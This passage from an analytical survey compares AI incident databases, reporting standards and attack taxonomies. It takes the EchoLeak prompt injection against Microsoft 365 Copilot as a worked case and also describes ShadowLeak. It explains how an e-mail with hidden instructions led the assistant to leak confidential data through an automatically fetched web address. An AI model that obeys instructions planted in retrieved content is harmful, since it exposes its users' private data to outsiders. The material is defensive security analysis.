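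Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, go furthest in trying to measure risk. They sort failures into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 incidents, and multiply likelihood by impact to get a score. They then adjust the score for factors such as regulation and where the system operates, and run simulations to show how much it could vary. But a collection of incidents can't by itself show how likely a failure is, because it includes the systems that caused harm but not the much larger number that ran without trouble.

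### Why the incident databases don't add up

When Bieringer and colleagues surveyed collections of AI incidents in June 2025, the AI Incident Database had over 1,000 entries, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) had 53, and MITRE had 31 case studies. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, gives figures for July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | What it collects |
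|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | Harms of all kinds, largely from news reports |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Reproducible security flaws that researchers submit |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Reproducible AI security problems |
| AVID | over 1,500 | Ethical and security problems, from research and news |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | Ethical and security problems, from research and news |
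| Political deepfakes database | 200 | Misuse of AI to make false images and recordings |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Attacks and demonstrations |

Adding these figures together would count some events twice. For example, the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both include a fraud in China in which criminals used face-swapping to get past facial recognition. The figures also count different things. Huntr lists flaws that may never have hurt anyone, while the OECD monitor lists harms that may not have involved a flaw or an attacker.

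The trends are also hard to interpret. AVID grew about 28-fold in 13 months, probably far more because it changed what it includes than because AI vulnerabilities rose 28-fold. In 2024, Pispa and Halunen criticised AVID for having no place for problems that arise after a model goes into use, and for categories that were too broad or too narrow. The figure for MITRE didn't change, but it appears to be out of date in the July table, since ATLAS already had 57 case studies in May 2026.

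*When it comes to AI incidents*, by some of the same researchers, explains why safety and security databases need different information. When a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, an unrelated driver received a fine. Nobody had attacked the camera, so publishing the details could only help. In another case, someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether. Publishing the details of that attack could help others repeat it, so whoever receives such a report has to find out how widely attackers already know the method before deciding what to release. A database of general harms has no field for recording how widely a method is known.

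### Proposals and standards by late 2026

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) is the most complete proposal for reporting AI flaws. It recommends a standard report form and defines flaws broadly enough to include problems without an attacker. It also asks companies to run disclosure programmes that promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Finally, it proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company that might be affected. A researcher who found a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would then make one report, and the centre would work out which companies needed it.

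Standards bodies have made more progress on a common form for incident reports than on a centre to collect them. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* set out 29 criteria for describing an incident. In March 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI published the first part of its own system, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting*. This part covers how organisations describe their collections, not the incidents themselves. Each organisation publishes a short record listing what collection it keeps, where to find it, whom to contact and who may use it, and any connected server can copy these records. A second part builds on the OECD's criteria, and a third covers security.

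ETSI adapted this design from GCVE, the decentralised numbering system from Luxembourg. Like the early CVE, it requires participants to agree on very little. It also has no central office that could run out of money. However, two collections can both take part while describing the same incident in incompatible ways, so the system makes the databases easier to find but doesn't make their entries comparable.

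*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* adds the detail missing from ETSI's first part, and ETSI chose it as the basis for a reporting standard in late 2025. The paper separates the vulnerability from the incident, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can exploit several vulnerabilities. Reporters also record which defences were in place and failed, and whether they think the attack would work on other systems.

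Three of the researchers tested the scheme by independently tagging five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the total number of different tags they used. The average was 0.71, compared with about 0.55 between ChatGPT and the human taggers. That is encouraging, but five incidents is a very small sample, and people who helped design a scheme will probably use it more consistently than others would. The three researchers agreed least about harm and about whether an attack would work elsewhere, which *Mind the Gap* had said nobody could yet determine. The scheme also doesn't cover AI agents, though the researchers were consulting another 20 experts in 2026 to extend it.

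An international standard is at an earlier stage. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* page describes a proposal for the data that an incident report should contain. Slides from NIST show that the standard's developers have studied CVE and ATLAS alongside the reporting systems for medical devices and unsafe consumer products. The medical and consumer product systems have long dealt with harm that involves no attacker, so they may be better models for much of what the AI databases collect.

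The CVE programme has had to deal with the many bugs that AI finds in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its forum on the subject in July 2026 (CVE Program, 2026). Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would initially run for six months and let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws they discover in other suppliers' products. If a supplier isn't a numbering authority and no other authority has acted, the AI company can publish a record after 72 hours, a deadline that assumes the supplier can recognise the flaw as its own.

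Neither ETSI's framework nor the ISO proposal creates the centre that Longpre and colleagues wanted, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works on five models would still have to contact each developer separately. Those developers would probably have a channel for reporting it, since the vendors with clear AI policies in the study by Piao and colleagues were typically model developers. Many companies that build products on those models would have no such channel.

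## One AI attack classified under several frameworks

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. Microsoft fixed it in 2025. The flaw has a CVE record and several published analyses, so it is a good case for comparing how different frameworks describe the same attack.

### From an e-mail to a leak

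*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents and follows the instructions. It puts confidential information into a web address in its answer. The program that displays the answer requests that address automatically, so the attacker receives the information without the employee clicking on anything.

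Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. It publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June and knew of no attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use. That seems too strong, since no criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, by the software developer Willison (2025), also describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's title makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no click.

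### The labels side by side

In the table, "inferred" marks labels that follow from a framework's definitions, not from a published classification of EchoLeak. The ATLAS labels come from the July data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant documents and adding them to a model's input.

| Framework | Labels for EchoLeak | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft |
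| CWE | CWE-74, a broad entry for injection | Microsoft |
| OWASP list for language models (2023 edition) | Prompt Injection; Excessive Agency; Insecure Output Handling; Sensitive Information Disclosure; Overreliance | Reddy and Gujral |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Inferred |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015); Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039) | Inferred |
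| ATLAS | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; RAG Poisoning; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; Data from AI Services: RAG Databases; LLM Data Leakage; LLM Response Rendering | Inferred |

An administrator can use the CVE number to confirm that a news story, an alert and Microsoft's advisory concern the same flaw. The rest of the record is of little use. In the copy at GCVE (2025), the one-sentence description calls the flaw "Ai command injection" and doesn't mention e-mail or retrieved documents. The record lists no version number because Microsoft runs the service itself. Someone responsible for another company's assistant couldn't tell from the record whether their assistant might have the same problem.

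Automatic scoring also works poorly for a service like this. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave a 7.2% probability that attackers would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, even though Microsoft had fixed the service for every customer 18 months earlier. That estimate was higher than those for about 94% of flaws.

The OWASP labels are more useful to a designer. Excessive Agency, for example, draws attention to Copilot's freedom to combine a stranger's e-mail with internal documents. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack fails if the assistant never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Insecure Output Handling suggests a different repair, checking the answer before another program acts on it. But the labels don't give the order of events, so a reader couldn't reconstruct the attack from them.

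Agent Goal Hijack adds little to Prompt Injection here. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says that OWASP's LLM list ranks risks in model behaviour and its agentic list ranks risks in autonomous behaviour. Copilot was answering a question, which sounds like model behaviour, but it also chose which documents to retrieve. From the agentic label, a defender can at least learn that an attacker may redirect a whole task, not just corrupt one answer.

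A defender learns from the NIST labels that the attacker is a third party and that the assistant's access to other resources is part of the problem. The labels don't identify the route the data took out.

ATLAS describes that route in the most detail. Its entry for LLM Response Rendering explains how displaying an answer can send private data to an attacker. A comparison with ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, shows why this detail is useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a hidden instruction in an e-mail made the tool search the user's inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The request came from the AI service, so the user's browser and the company's devices might have had no record of it.

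EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would both count as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure under OWASP's list, and as indirect prompt injection under NIST's taxonomy. In ATLAS, EchoLeak's last step fits LLM Response Rendering, while ShadowLeak's fits Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. A company could use this difference when choosing defenses, because blocking automatic requests from its employees' browsers might stop EchoLeak but not ShadowLeak.

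Both attacks were possible because of a general condition that none of these labels covers. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has some way to send data out. Each of the three may be acceptable by itself, and a useful assistant often needs all of them. A designer can check for the combination before anyone has found an attack, which is harder with a list of techniques that describes each part separately.

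### Where careful people could choose differently

Microsoft even changed the weakness type, replacing CWE-77, command injection, with the broader CWE-74 on 20 February 2026, according to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, was last modified in August 2025 and lists CWE-77. An analyst could also argue for CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry, despite the doubts about using it for indirect injection. Another could choose CWE-1426, because the application failed to check Copilot's output.

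The severity scores also differ. Under CVSS 3.1, Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical) and the NVD gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could read a great deal of data over the internet, with little effort and no password. Microsoft also judged that the attacker could alter some data and that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component, but the NVD disagreed on both points.

How far the damage reached matters more, because changing only that answer would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. It is also hard to answer for an AI assistant. The damage spread beyond Copilot if the mailbox is a separate system, but not if Copilot's access to the mailbox makes it part of Copilot.

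Microsoft and the NVD agreed that EchoLeak needed no user interaction, although the attack worked only after an employee had asked Copilot a question. GitLab scored its own prompt injection flaw as requiring user interaction. If the NVD had done the same for EchoLeak, the score would have been 6.5, or medium. Scorers can therefore give defensible answers to the same eight questions and rate EchoLeak anywhere from medium to critical.

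In ATLAS, EchoLeak's injection fits two sub-techniques. Indirect covers instructions that reach a model through a separate data source, and Triggered covers instructions that take effect after a user's action or another event. EchoLeak's instructions arrived by e-mail and took effect when a user asked Copilot a question, so they meet both definitions. MITRE's description of Triggered specifically mentions AI agents, which makes Indirect a slightly better fit for Copilot.

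Other disagreements look more like mistakes. Aviatrix, a cloud networking company, includes "User Execution: Malicious Link" among its labels for an attack built on EchoLeak, although EchoLeak was notable mainly because nobody had to click a link. Aviatrix also lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", but CISA's assessment in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none". Such an error could spread into ATLAS, which reserves its highest maturity level for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. In the July file, all six techniques in the table have the middle level, Demonstrated, which is right for an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out.

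### Attacks without an entry

Every framework has a place for EchoLeak, so this example can't reveal what the frameworks omit. In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own list of attacks to ATLAS and NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and named several they thought were missing. The last column gives each attack's status in the July 2026 ATLAS file.

| Attack | Missing in mid-2025 from | ATLAS in July 2026 |
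|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference: deducing a private fact about a person in the training data | ATLAS | Partly covered by Invert AI Model, which mentions reconstructing sensitive features |
| Property inference: deducing general facts about the training data | ATLAS | Covered in the text of Infer Training Data Membership |
| Prompt stealing: working out a prompt from what the model produced | ATLAS | No clear match; one entry covers extracting the system prompt |
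| Adversarial fine-tuning: retraining a model for a harmful purpose | ATLAS and NIST | Covered in the text of Poison AI Model and LLM Jailbreak |
| Rowhammer: corrupting memory by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of it | ATLAS | No entry |
| Code injection, for instance through a model file | NIST | Covered, as it was in 2025 |

So about half of the gaps in ATLAS have closed, or were never complete gaps. MITRE last edited the entry on training data membership in May 2026, but the phrase that covers property inference may have been there before that edit. Kiribuchi and colleagues may have wanted a separate entry for it. A tester who searches ATLAS for "property inference" won't find that entry, even though it covers the attack, so the count of missing attacks depends partly on how finely one divides them.

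NIST's 2025 edition is still its latest, and it has no identifiers for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning. The omission of code injection is partly deliberate, because the 2024 edition had a section on dangerous model files that NIST dropped in 2025.

A much larger comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026), scored 16 frameworks on how well they cover systems in which several AI agents share tools, memory and messages. The researchers had a generative AI model look for threats in each part of an 86-chapter description of such systems. A specialist certified by NVIDIA reviewed the roughly 1,700 threats the model proposed. The researchers organised the risks into 193 main threats in nine categories and scored each framework on each threat on a three-point scale.

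In one of the threats, an agent shows a person an approval screen for "Update customer record", and the person agrees without seeing that the action directly changes a live database. When several agents are involved, one approval may start a chain of actions that no single screen displays.

OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best on system development and operation. The two weakest categories were non-determinism (an agent may act differently each time), with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

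Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category, which seems incompatible with OWASP's total of 65.3%. The percentage is probably an average score divided by the maximum of three, since 1.96 out of 3 is 65.3%. If the scale starts at one, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, and OWASP's result would be about 48% of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

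The threat list also favours some frameworks over others. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to propose only threats that differ from those already documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's taxonomy, so that taxonomy was unlikely to score well. EchoLeak needed only one assistant, so a framework could describe it perfectly without scoring any higher in this comparison. If the AI-generated threats are realistic, the scores are a reasonable guide to what frameworks lack for multi-agent systems, but they don't show which framework is best for AI security in general.

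### Crosswalks and what they lose

Companies that use more than one framework need to translate between them, and at present they do this with a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. One example is the appendix to OWASP's 2026 list for language models, which cites fixed versions of nine frameworks. According to Cyber Security News, these include ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, two NIST documents on managing AI risk, a set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, and two of OWASP's own publications. NIST's taxonomy of attacks doesn't seem to be among the nine, so someone with a report labelled NISTAML.015 would need another table.

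OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, is far bigger. It matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and international standards. A company that has found a prompt injection flaw can use it to look up which requirements the flaw may affect. This makes coordination easier, because a tester and a compliance officer can discuss the same problem without first learning each other's framework.

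The difficulty is that a category in one framework rarely has the same boundaries as a category in another. A small example comes from mr-akuma, in *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal site. One row, "Prompt and Input Manipulation", has these matches, among others:

- Prompt Injection and System Prompt Leakage, from OWASP's 2025 list
- Agent Goal Hijack, from OWASP's agentic list
- LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Prompt Obfuscation, from ATLAS

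An analyst who has labelled EchoLeak as LLM Prompt Injection and uses this row to look up the OWASP category will find two, Prompt Injection and System Prompt Leakage. The second doesn't fit, because EchoLeak leaked e-mail and files, not Copilot's system prompt. A team that uses the row in the other direction, starting with a leaked system prompt, will find LLM Prompt Obfuscation, a way of hiding an attack. ATLAS has an entry for extracting system prompts, but the row doesn't include it.

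The site rightly warns that the categories match only at the level of broad domains. A table that marked each match as equal, broader, narrower or partly overlapping would lose less information. Even then, errors build up when someone translates twice, for instance from ATLAS to OWASP and from OWASP to a legal requirement. CVE's founders could connect many databases through one list because entries from different scanners usually referred to the same flaw, whereas attack categories in the same row of a table may overlap only partly.

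Crosswalks also go out of date. In 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched attacks to ATLAS entries that included AML.T0019, for publishing poisoned datasets, and AML.T0058, for publishing poisoned models. Both identifiers are missing from the July 2026 file, so a reader who looks up either one will at least notice that something is wrong. The material is now under a new entry, AML.T0115.

Reusing a number for a different technique is more dangerous. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched code injection to AML.T0018.001, which they listed as "Inject Payload". That number now belongs to Modify AI Model Architecture, and malicious code inside a model file is AML.T0018.002. MITRE created the .002 entry in April 2025, so the match may have been out of date before Kiribuchi and colleagues published it. MITRE also has trouble keeping its own references up to date. In the July file, the entry on using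 stolen session cookies refers to the technique for stealing them, but the link leads to Deploy AI Agent.

Reddy and Gujral's classification of EchoLeak is also out of date, because it uses codes from OWASP's 2023 list, most of which now refer to other risks. Their comparison with the web Top 10 is outdated too, because it uses server-side request forgery, a category OWASP has since merged into Broken Access Control.

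Citing fixed versions prevents misunderstandings but doesn't keep a crosswalk current. OWASP published its appendix on 3 August 2026. By late September MITRE appeared to have renamed an ATLAS tactic, and in October it released a new version of ATT&CK. Checking all 51 vulnerabilities against every monthly release of ATLAS would mean reviewing 612 matches a year, for just one of the 25 frameworks. Software can find identifiers that have disappeared, but somebody has to read the definitions to notice that a category has broadened.

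OWASP also changes its own lists. PkgStats' *genai security crosswalk* page preserves the project description of an earlier version, which had 41 entries from three lists, including the 2025 list for language models. OWASP replaced that list in August, so both sides of the table had to change.

### Fragmentation or several maps

jinnu92's *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a guide on a personal site, defends having many frameworks by comparing them to maps. A street map won't give the height of a hiking trail, and a topographic map won't help a driver find petrol. On this view, OWASP's lists show what can go wrong, ATLAS shows how attackers carry out attacks, and NIST's risk management framework helps organise the work of prevention.

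EchoLeak partly supports this. The CVE number identifies the flaw, ATLAS describes the route the data took, and OWASP's categories suggest where to change the design. A single framework that did all three would probably be too long for beginners and updated too slowly for investigators.

The comparison works less well for frameworks that answer the same question, which are more like street maps of one town with different street names. Prompt Injection, Agent Goal Hijack and Indirect Prompt Injection are three lists' names for nearly the same part of EchoLeak. A company that has recorded one learns little from adding the other two, but it may have to add them because a customer, an auditor and a supplier each use a different list.

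Nobody has measured how much time companies spend on such translation, so it's hard to say whether the waste is serious or only irritating. But the incentives favour more of it. Kiribuchi and colleagues write that they want their new scheme to complement existing frameworks, not replace them. If OWASP adds it to the crosswalk, the maintainers will have up to 51 more matches to make.
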